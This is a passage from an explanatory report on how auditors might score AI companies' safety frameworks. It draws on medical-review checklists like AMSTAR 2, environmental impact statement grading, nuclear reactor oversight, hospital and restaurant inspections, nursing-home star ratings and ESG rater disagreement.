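- checked for publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished.

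The overall rating depends on how many critical items a review fails.

| Confidence in the review | Critical flaws | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| High | None | None or one |
| Moderate | None | More than one |
| Low | One | Any number |
| Critically low | More than one | Any number |

Shea and colleagues strongly recommend against adding up the items, because a total could hide a critical weakness. People often calculated totals with the original AMSTAR, and its website made this easy. A framework auditor who publishes 65 marks should expect readers to average them, even if the accompanying text advises against it.

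Users may change which items are critical to suit their subject, but they should do so before they start. For instance, if a review covers only high-quality trials, the items on risk of bias may matter less. An audit of frameworks could allow similar changes for companies that don't release their models' weights, but every exception makes companies' ratings harder to compare.

AMSTAR 2 also dropped the original tool's "not applicable" and "cannot answer" options. Shea and colleagues considered every item relevant to modern reviews, and wanted missing information to count as "no" so that authors wouldn't get the benefit of the doubt. The raters found that this forced them to make judgements. Counting missing information as "no" suits framework audits, since a commitment that isn't in the text doesn't bind anyone. But without a "not applicable" option, the auditor has to be sure that each criterion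 applies to every company, and some didn't when Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments.

Three pairs of raters tested AMSTAR 2 on 54 reviews. Of the 50 kappas for individual items, 46 showed at least moderate agreement. One pair had helped develop the tool, and they agreed with each other no better than the other pairs did. This is mildly reassuring for auditors who worry that only a checklist's developers can apply it consistently, although there was only one such pair and the other pairs graded different reviews.

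These kappas are for single items. Lunny and colleagues (2024) note that AMSTAR 2 has a rule for the overall rating but none for how to rate each item. One rater might accept a brief mention of publication bias, while another might want a statistical test. If the item is critical, that difference can change the review's overall rating.

### When almost everything gets the lowest rating

The most common complaint about AMSTAR 2 is that it gives nearly every review a bad rating. *The application of AMSTAR2 in 32 overviews of systematic reviews* (De Santis, Lorenz and colleagues, 2021) collected ratings of reviews about treatments for mental and behavioural disorders. Of 349 reviews, 68% were rated critically low, 21% low, 4% moderate and 6% high.

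Later examples look similar. *Effects of exercise and physical activity on circulating inflammaging- and immunosenescence-related biomarkers* put 20 of its 21 reviews in the two lowest classes, and *Probiotics in Irritable Bowel Syndrome* put all 27 of its reviews there. One critical item explains much of the second result. None of the 27 reviews listed the studies it excluded and why, and that omission alone rules out a rating above "low".

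Lorenz, Matthias and colleagues (2020), in *AMSTAR 2 overall confidence rating*, asked whether AMSTAR 2 fails to distinguish between reviews or just requires high quality. De Santis and colleagues found some support for both explanations. Reviews that included only randomised trials did no better than the rest, and neither did reviews published after AMSTAR 2 came out. But Cochrane reviews did much better, making up 77% of the reviews rated high and only about 1% of those rated critically low.

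Cochrane's good results don't fully validate AMSTAR 2, because some of the tool's items come from Cochrane's own instruments, so reviews that follow Cochrane's rules will naturally do well on it. However, AMSTAR 2 isn't unusually strict. *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews* compared it with ROBIS, another tool for grading reviews. AMSTAR 2 rated 73% of the reviews low or critically low, and ROBIS rated 81% at high risk of bias. The two tools gave opposite ratings to 9% of the reviews. Since most of their items overlap, their agreement could mean that many reviews are poor or that both tools apply similarly high standards.

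A framework audit could easily end up with the same problem. SaferAI gives all twelve companies 0% for having a quantified risk tolerance and for not interfering with outside evaluators. If an auditor made both criteria critical and used AMSTAR 2's rule, every company would be in the lowest class. That might be a fair verdict on the industry, but readers couldn't use it to choose between companies, and a company that fixed one of the two flaws would rise only to "low".

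An auditor should therefore test the list of critical criteria on real scores before adopting it. If every company fails a criterion, the auditor can still keep it on the checklist and report that result as a finding. The criterion should become critical only if the auditor is willing to call every framework unacceptable until one meets it. That may be reasonable for non-interference, which any company could promise.

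The list of critical items and the rule for using it also have to be public. Pieper, Lorenz and colleagues (2021), in *Authors should clearly report how they derived the overall rating when applying AMSTAR 2*, investigated whether three different schemes for the overall rating lead to different results. The probiotics paper shows why readers need to know the scheme. In it, 21 of the 27 reviews lacked a prior protocol, and all 27 failed the item on excluded studies. Both items are critical, so under the standard rule at least 21 reviews should be critically low, but the paper puts only 18 in that class. The raters may have treated some of the failures as partial, or they may have made a mistake. An auditor can avoid such mismatches by having a spreadsheet calculate the class from the marks.

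De Santis and colleagues add that AMSTAR 2 is very sensitive to poor reporting, since leaving out information on just two items can be enough for the lowest rating. Authors who searched the literature thoroughly could be marked down because they described the search badly. This objection carries less weight against a framework audit, because the text of a safety framework is itself the commitment, while the text of a medical review is evidence of what its authors did. If a company uses a safeguard but never mentions it in its framework, it can drop that safeguard without breaking a promise.

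### Grading environmental impact statements

One of the most widely used checklists for environmental impact statements is the review package that Lee and Colley published at the University of Manchester in 1990. Training materials, including the EIA Training Resource Manual's *Procedures for Reviewing EIA Reports* (2002), have adapted it. The package arranges its topics in a hierarchy, like SaferAI's tree. Reviewers give letter grades to narrow topics, then to the broader topics above them, and finally to the whole statement. They use their judgement at each level instead of calculating a weighted average as SaferAI does, so one serious omission can outweigh several minor strengths. Two reviewers grade each statement independently and then compare their results.

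The European Union has its own checklist, in the European Communities' *Guidance on EIA* (2001), with 143 questions in seven sections. Peterson (2010), in *Drivers of Effectiveness of Environmental Assessment*, used it to test the quality of statements in Estonia. Peterson's reviewers graded from A to E. A C means the statement has gaps, but none vital to the decision about the project. D and E mean the information is inadequate.

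A single reviewer graded 50 statements and gave 68% of them an overall C or better. Yet in four of the seven sections, including the one on the project's likely effects, more than half of the grades for individual questions were D or E. The reviewer may have reasonably decided that most of the gaps were unimportant. But a lenient reviewer would have produced the same pattern, and readers can't tell the difference without written reasons. Peterson warns that a statement shouldn't get a positive grade if any key information is incomplete, which in effect makes complete key information a critical criterion.

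This suggests that framework auditors could calculate the weighted average and let raters use their judgement to depart from it, as long as they explain each departure. Anyone who thinks the raters were too generous can then dispute a specific explanation.

The section on reducing environmental damage was one of the weakest. The proposed measures were often vague, and the companies behind the projects hadn't firmly committed to them. Framework auditors will recognise the problem. One possible cause, which Peterson discusses, is that the company behind a project pays the experts who write the statement and can influence which alternatives they consider. AI companies write their own frameworks, so they have even more control over what to leave out.

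Unlike framework auditors, environmental reviewers grade a statement for a particular decision, whether to approve a project, so they can ask whether a gap matters to that decision. A framework has many readers with different purposes, and a gap that is unimportant to an investor could be vital to a biosecurity official. Once a project goes ahead, people can also measure its effects and compare them with the statement's predictions, a check that framework auditors lack.

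### Individual and group grades

Peterson also had several people grade the same statement. Fifteen reviewers graded it alone, and then five groups of three graded it together.

| Overall grade | 15 individuals | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 1 |

The individual reviewers disagreed on the most important question, whether the statement was good enough. Nine passed it and six failed it. Only 51 of the 105 possible pairs of reviewers (49%) agreed, so a second reviewer would have confirmed the first one's verdict about as often as a coin toss would. Statements near the borderline are hard to grade, but the grade also has the most influence in those cases.

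The groups were stricter on several sections, and reviewers said they often changed their minds during the discussion. Peterson suggests that a group has wider expertise than any one person, but mentions group polarisation, in which discussion pushes people towards a more extreme view. *Quality of environmental impact statements and variability of scrutiny by reviewers*, the journal article on the experiment, describes group assessment as more critical and suggests that authorities could reconsider having individuals assess statements.

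Four of the five groups (80%) passed the statement, compared with 60% of the individuals, so the overall grades don't support the idea that groups are stricter. Five groups are also too few to show that groups are more lenient. A majority vote among three of the 15 reviewers, picked at random, would have passed the statement about 66% of the time, which is consistent with four passes out of five.

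So the experiment gives framework auditors a strong reason not to rely on one rater, but only a weak reason to prefer discussion to a vote. A group can still be useful if its members have different expertise. The reviewers explained that no single person knew enough about all the air, water and waste effects of a complex project. Safety frameworks are just as varied, with sections on biology, computer security and corporate governance.

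In a 2011 critique of checklist-based evaluation, Põder and Lukki concluded that graders need different skills to judge whether an environmental impact statement contains all the relevant information than to judge whether that information is reliable. A careful reader without specialist training can check that a statement predicts the effect on groundwater, but it takes a hydrologist to tell whether the prediction is believable.

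A single mark on a framework often combines checking what the text contains with judging whether it is adequate. Take a threshold for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Any trained rater can check that the threshold exists, is specific, and has a stated consequence for crossing it, but biosecurity specialists would need to judge whether it is low enough to prevent an attack. An auditor could split such criteria in two, with general raters marking the first part for every company and specialists marking only the second. Disagreements among the specialists would then no longer affect the marks for what the text contains.

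## What inspections and company ratings show

Nuclear regulators, hospital inspectors and the firms that sell company ratings to investors grade whole organisations, whereas reviewers of medical trials and environmental statements grade documents. The organisations can lose money or customers over a bad grade. They often dispute their ratings and sometimes game them, and AI developers may do the same once their scores matter to regulators or insurers.

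### Why American nuclear regulators gave up grades

In the 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave reactors letter grades twice a year. The lowest possible grade was a C, which meant acceptable performance. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, recounts in *Reactor Oversight Process* that Three Mile Island had B's shortly before the worst accident in US nuclear power history.

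After the accident, the NRC introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, or SALP. The NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024) explains that staff graded each plant every 12 to 24 months in areas such as maintenance and engineering. Senior managers kept a watch list of troubled plants. A plant on the list usually shut down for one or two years to fix its problems, which may have cost $250 million to $500 million. But the heads of the NRC's regional offices could overrule the managers' decisions, and regions treated similar problems differently. By the late 1990s, the public, the industry and Congress were complaining that the NRC's assessments were subjective and unpredictable.

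In March 1998, NRC staff proposed something close to a checklist audit. They would score each inspection finding by its importance for safety, add up the scores in each area and compare the totals with thresholds. The agency's commissioners had doubts about the proposal, including its scoring. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, proposed judging plants by objective indicators, each with its own threshold. The NRC combined thresholds of this kind with inspections, tried the result at a few plants for six months in 1999, and introduced it everywhere on April 2, 2000, as the Reactor Oversight Process.

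In *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, the Union of Concerned Scientists rates the new process as better than SALP, with some flaws. The group had a representative on the panel that evaluated the trial. Its view matters because critics could reasonably distrust a system that the regulated companies helped to design.

### Sorting findings by the risk of core damage

Under the new process, the NRC gives a colour to every inspection finding and to every performance indicator, a statistic that plants report each quarter. Where it can, it chooses the colour by estimating the rise in core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year of operation that damage the reactor's core.

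| Colour | Safety significance | Rise in core-damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Too small to need extra attention from the NRC |
| White | Low | Up to 10⁻⁵, or one accident in 100,000 years |
| Yellow | Moderate | Up to 10⁻⁴ |
| Red | High | More than 10⁻⁴ |

Suppose a plant's core-damage frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year when a backup pump works and 14 × 10⁻⁵ when it doesn't (invented numbers). Inspectors find that the pump was broken for three months. The fault raised the frequency by (14 − 2) × 10⁻⁵ × 0.25, or 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the finding is Yellow. If the pump had been broken for only two weeks, the rise would be about 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the finding would be White. The NRC assumes that a fault like this would keep happening at the same rate if the plant didn't correct its cause.

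Weighting findings by measured risk in this way takes a lot of data. The NRC needs a model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to damage the core, with a probability for each combination. It also needs to know which equipment a fault disabled and for how long. Even nuclear regulators can't do this for every finding. A badly run evacuation drill, for example, doesn't make core damage more likely, and the NRC bases some of its methods for assessing findings on its staff's expert judgement.

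AI safety has no comparable model, but a framework auditor can still use wide bands like the NRC's. The NRC wanted neighbouring thresholds far enough apart, for instance by a factor of ten, to limit false alarms. If estimates are spread evenly over a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale, doubling all of them moves only about 30% into the next band. Replacing SaferAI's seven marks with three or four clearly distinct bands would likewise reduce disputes over neighbouring marks.

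### From a colour to an action

A table called the Action Matrix uses the colours to place each plant in one of five columns, which range from plants that can manage their own corrections to plants with unacceptable performance. The column determines the range of responses, which include extra inspections, meetings with managers and, in the last column, an order to shut down. According to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), only the agency's most senior manager can approve a different response, and the commissioners must be told about every exception.

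The NRC doesn't average the colours, so good results elsewhere can't cancel out a White finding. The NRC (2025) put 85 of the country's 94 reactors in the top category for 2024. The other nine were in the second category because they had one or two items of low safety significance to resolve. The categories work well for deciding where to send inspectors, but they are almost no help in ranking the 85 reactors in the top category.

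One Red finding doesn't necessarily make a whole plant unacceptable, because a reactor has several layers of protection and the others may still work. Auditors could also choose the critical criteria for a safety framework this way, by asking whether any other commitment would still prevent a catastrophe if a given one failed. A company with weak incident-reporting rules might still catch a dangerous model in testing, but that achieves little if the company has no duty to act on the test results.

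Framework auditors can decide in advance how they will respond to a serious finding, even though they can't shut a company down. For example, they might promise to rescore a company within a month if it weakens its pause commitment, and to publish the result immediately. The NRC similarly reassesses a plant whenever new performance data arrives. An auditor who waited for the next annual edition would leave an outdated score in public for months.

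The Reactor Oversight Process has had failures too. Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had only green ratings in the first quarter of 2002 and seemed to be the best performer in the Midwest, but it shut down that quarter. Afterwards, a task force recommended that the NRC also consider assessments by other organisations, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023) describes this as a way for the agency to check its own process. Framework auditors could check theirs by looking for companies that another group rates very differently and explaining each difference.

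Many small problems can also add up to a large one, and a system that reacts to serious findings may miss this. In 1999, the commissioners told staff to stop looking for a way to measure the combined risk of numerous minor problems. Twenty slightly vague commitments in a framework could add up in the same way, which is another reason to publish an ordinary average beside any system of bands.

The NRC has also tested one of its softer measures, an official concern that staff used to raise when many of a plant's findings had a similar underlying cause, such as poor human performance. In 2014, staff concluded that these concerns didn't predict declining performance and weren't worth the resources they took, so they changed the criteria. Framework auditors can't yet run such a test, so they shouldn't claim too much for criteria like leadership's commitment to safety.

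Nuclear plants sometimes accepted the stated cause of a finding and disputed it only after several findings with the same cause had accumulated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now gives them 30 days to object. A company that sees its draft scores should also have a deadline for objecting, because otherwise it will object only to the scores that turn out to matter.

### How often inspectors agree

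Unlike nuclear inspectors, who can refer to a risk model, hospital inspectors mostly have to use their judgement. In England, the Care Quality Commission rates whether hospitals are safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led, giving each of these five domains one of four ratings, from inadequate to outstanding. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, asked 286 inspectors to assign a domain and a rating to each of ten short extracts from old inspection reports.

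| Krippendorff's alpha | Individual inspectors | Simulated groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the domain | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Choosing the rating | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The inspectors agreed fairly well about how good a service was but much less about which domain the evidence belonged to. Framework raters could have the same problem. Suppose a company promises that outside experts will review its safety tests. One rater might count this towards external audits and another towards the validation of risk models. Even if they rate the promise equally highly, their scores could differ because the criteria carry different weights. The auditor should therefore specify which criterion each common type of commitment counts towards, and whether it can count twice. When two raters disagree on a mark, it also helps to check whether they based it on the same sentence.

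Boyd and colleagues formed the groups in the table on a computer and took a majority vote of the members' individual answers. The members never met, so the gain came from having more votes. In real inspections, Boyd and colleagues saw team members usefully challenge each other, but also saw rushed meetings and discussions that moved members' views further apart. A framework auditor who doesn't have time for long meetings could get some of the benefit by collecting more independent marks.

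Agreement varied a lot between extracts, which the overall alpha of 0.79 does not show. For one extract, 93% of inspectors chose "good". For another, 51% chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good", so two inspectors picked at random would agree only about half the time.

Differences in profession and experience explained little of the disagreement. Some of it came from questions the rating scale left open. In one real inspection, a team discussed a department that had had three "never events" (serious errors that should never happen) in six months. One member couldn't see how anyone could call the department good, while another was impressed by the precautions it had since introduced. The Commission's policy was to rate current quality, but some inspectors gave credit for improvement anyway. A framework rater faces the same choice when a company promises to set a threshold next year,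 so the anchor has to state whether a plan earns any marks.

A checklist of 65 criteria may also be too long. Boyd and colleagues cite research on nursing homes that suggests a few broad standards can be more reliable than many detailed ones, partly because inspectors can keep them all in mind during a visit. This is a smaller problem for framework raters, who can reread the text for each criterion. But detail doesn't guarantee agreement. Dutch nursing-home inspectors differed significantly on 14 of 25 criteria, and another Dutch study found widely different interpretations even with a highly structured checklist.

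A typical hospital inspection produced 40 ratings, which the Commission combined into broader ones. Even if 95% of the ratings were right, two would be wrong on average. Boyd and colleagues argue that one or two such errors shouldn't change the overall rating, but that under the Commission's formula they arguably could. Critical criteria create the same risk in a framework audit, where one or two wrong ratings could change the overall result.

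The study took place during a pilot and used extracts without context, so its figures don't show how reliable the Commission's published ratings were. Framework auditors can still copy the design with little effort. Having thirty people score twenty passages from superseded frameworks online would show which rating anchors are unclear before the real audit begins.

### Peer review among restaurant inspectors

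The health department of King County, which includes Seattle, sent food inspectors into restaurants side by side. Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016) reports that the inspectors, all highly trained, disagreed 60% of the time when they observed identical conditions.

Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, tested a remedy in a randomised trial. The department randomly assigned half its inspectors to peer review, in which they spent one day a week for 16 weeks inspecting with a randomly chosen colleague. Ho then compared the two halves on more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to record 17% to 19% more violations and appeared to reduce the differences between them. The county made peer review standard practice.

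The effect on independent inspections is the most useful finding for framework auditors because it suggests that raters who score a sample together may become more consistent on everything else. An auditor with a small budget should therefore do the double scoring at the start. But a team of two can't rotate partners as King County did, and two people who always work together may simply develop the same habits.

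According to Stanford Lawyer, the additional violations came from inspectors who had been reluctant to record any, so inspections became more consistent because lenient inspectors became stricter. This was probably an improvement, since a restaurant inspector is more likely to overlook a violation than to imagine one. It is less obvious whether framework raters tend to be too lenient or too strict. A strict rater may be penalising a company for failing to use the expected phrase, and if that rater is persuasive, they could lead the whole team to make the same mistake. If peer review does make raters stricter, it will also cause rater drift between editions.

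### Nursing homes that improved on paper

Restaurant ratings come from inspectors' visits, but much of the American rating system for nursing homes relied on what the homes reported about themselves. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of public health insurance for older people, has given homes one to five stars since 2008. According to Brookings (2016), a think tank report, CMS started with the stars from an on-site inspection. It added one if the home earned five stars for either staffing or quality of care, both self-reported, and took one away if the home earned only one star for either.

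A home with three stars from its inspection could reach four overall by reporting excellent staffing. Improving from three stars to four on staffing would not raise the overall rating, so homes just below five stars for staffing had the strongest reason to exaggerate.

The research behind the Brookings article covered more than 1,200 California nursing homes from 2009 to 2013, according to Healthcare Finance News. NIHCM, a foundation that summarised the findings, reports that homes with more to gain financially were more likely to raise their overall rating through self-reporting. Self-reported scores correlated little with inspection results, either at the time or later.

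That doesn't prove that the homes lied, because a home could hire more nurses and still fail an inspection for a dirty kitchen. But the researchers also looked at residents' complaints, which came through independent third parties. The inspection ratings predicted complaints and the overall ratings didn't, which would be strange if the extra stars had reflected better care. Brookings estimates that 6% to 12% of the homes in the study were likely inflators. *The Relationship Between Reported Staffing and Expenditures in Nursing Homes* found that once the star ratings began, the staffing that homes reported tracked the staff spending in their accounts less closely.

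The Center for Medicare Advocacy, which campaigns for patients, reports that CMS and the White House announced plans to rely less on self-reported data. The GAO, Congress's auditor, also credits CMS with trying to improve the data behind the ratings. By 2018, a nursing home with only one star for inspections could get at most two overall, so its self-reported figures couldn't make up for a very bad inspection.

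Framework audits are easier to game than nursing home star ratings in one respect, because the company writes all the evidence and nobody inspects anything. But adding a promise to a framework differs from reporting nurses who don't exist, because the promise is a real commitment even if the developer made it only to get a better score. A developer games the audit by making the promise and then not keeping it.

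Framework auditors can adapt the method researchers used to detect the inflation, which compared figures that homes could easily change with evidence that homes didn't control. An auditor could record which marks rose between editions and how hard each improvement would be to fake. If nearly all of a company's gains came from general statements about culture and responsibility, and none from dated or measurable commitments, the auditor should tell readers. Missed reports, whistleblower complaints and, from 2028, the published summaries of Illinois's compliance audits could serve as the outside evidence.

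The star ratings also show the danger of awarding a bonus at a single cut-off. If an audit gives a company a higher overall grade for reaching 50%, companies at 48% will look for the two points that are easiest to gain. A critical criterion creates a similar temptation, and the auditor should demand the most specific evidence for scores just above the cut-off.

### Why ESG raters disagree

ESG ratings are the closest example to framework ratings, because competing organisations use different methods to rate the same companies' environmental, social and governance practices, mostly for investors. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major raters, including MSCI and S&P Global. It sorted all their indicators into one common list of categories and divided the disagreement between their ratings into three parts.

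| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Raters score the same category differently | 56% |
| Scope | Raters include different categories | 38% |
| Weights | Raters give the same categories different importance | 6% |

A simplified example with two imaginary auditors of the same safety framework shows how such a split works. Auditor A gives 60% for governance and 40% for safeguards, weights them equally and reports 50%. Auditor B gives 20% for governance, 40% for safeguards and 10% for whistleblower protection, with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and reports 30%. Now change B's audit into A's one step at a time:

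| Step | B's total |
|---|---|
| Original | 30% |
| Leave out whistleblower protection and rescale the weights | 35% |
| Use A's mark for governance | 45% |
| Use A's weights | 50% |

Scope accounts for 5 points of the 20-point gap, measurement for 10 and weights for 5. Taking the steps in a different order would give a slightly different split. Anyone could break down the gap between two real framework audits this way if both auditors published their marks and weights for the same texts.

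The ESG result suggests that framework auditors should spend more time on anchors and rules of evidence than on debating weights. Weights still matter within a single audit, since modest changes to SaferAI's weights can reorder the companies in the middle of its ranking. The exact shares won't carry over to framework audits, because ESG raters can use entirely different data for the same category. One may judge how a company treats its workers from staff turnover, and another from lawsuits. Two auditors who read the same published framework should differ less on measurement, though an audit that also uses surveys and press reports would differ more on scope.

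Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a halo effect among the raters, which they call a "rater effect". This suggests that scoring one criterion at a time across all companies is worth the inconvenience.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against standardising ESG ratings, because it would fix an imperfect measure in place, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. They also argue that the existing ratings contain useful information despite the noise. Framework audits are even newer than ESG ratings, so it makes sense to let several methods compete, provided that outsiders can trace why their results differ.

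### Past scores that changed

Researchers also need to know what score a rater gave at the time. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found widespread changes to the historical ESG scores of Refinitiv, a major provider. They compared data downloaded in September 2018 with data downloaded in September 2020, according to *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"* (Liang, 2021), an economist's commentary on an earlier version of the paper. Scores were lower in the later download for 87% of the observations.

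A change of method explains part of this. Klement, who writes about investing, reports from the paper that typically only 70% to 80% of the companies in the top quarter stayed there after the new method. For governance, fewer than half did. But the rewriting continued beyond that one change. Liang adds that Refinitiv often didn't announce it. A spokesperson for the provider rejected the study's claims, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*

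The rewriting could mislead anyone who used the scores to study performance. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner found that better ESG scores were linked to better stock returns in the rewritten data but not in the original data. An investor could have bought shares based on a pattern that didn't exist in the scores available at the time.

Framework auditors could create the same illusion without meaning to. Suppose a company has a serious accident in 2027, and an auditor then rereads its 2025 framework, notices a weakness and lowers the old score. Low scores would later appear to predict accidents, although the auditor lowered this one because of the accident. Any study of whether scores predict accidents should therefore use the original scores. Outsiders can keep a record of these by saving a copy of each edition of the ratings.

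### Regulating the raters

The European Union now regulates ESG raters directly under its ESG Ratings Regulation, which has applied since July 2, 2026. The European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them, according to its *ESG Rating Providers*. Linklaters reports that firms already operating on January 2, 2025 must apply for authorisation by November 2, 2026. The law requires raters to disclose their methods and sources of information and aims to prevent conflicts of interest, as A&O Shearman's *EU Regulation on environmental, social and governance rating activities published* explains. More detailed rules followed in July, including one on separating a rater's different activities.

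The regulation applies to ratings issued on a professional basis, so a non-profit that publishes framework scores for free is probably outside it. A group that sells assessments of AI companies' governance to European investors should get legal advice. Either kind of auditor could adopt the disclosure duties voluntarily.

Disclosure would let readers see whether two auditors disagree because they read different documents or because one of them misread a sentence. It wouldn't make the auditors agree, and it would have done little to stop a nursing home from exaggerating its staffing.
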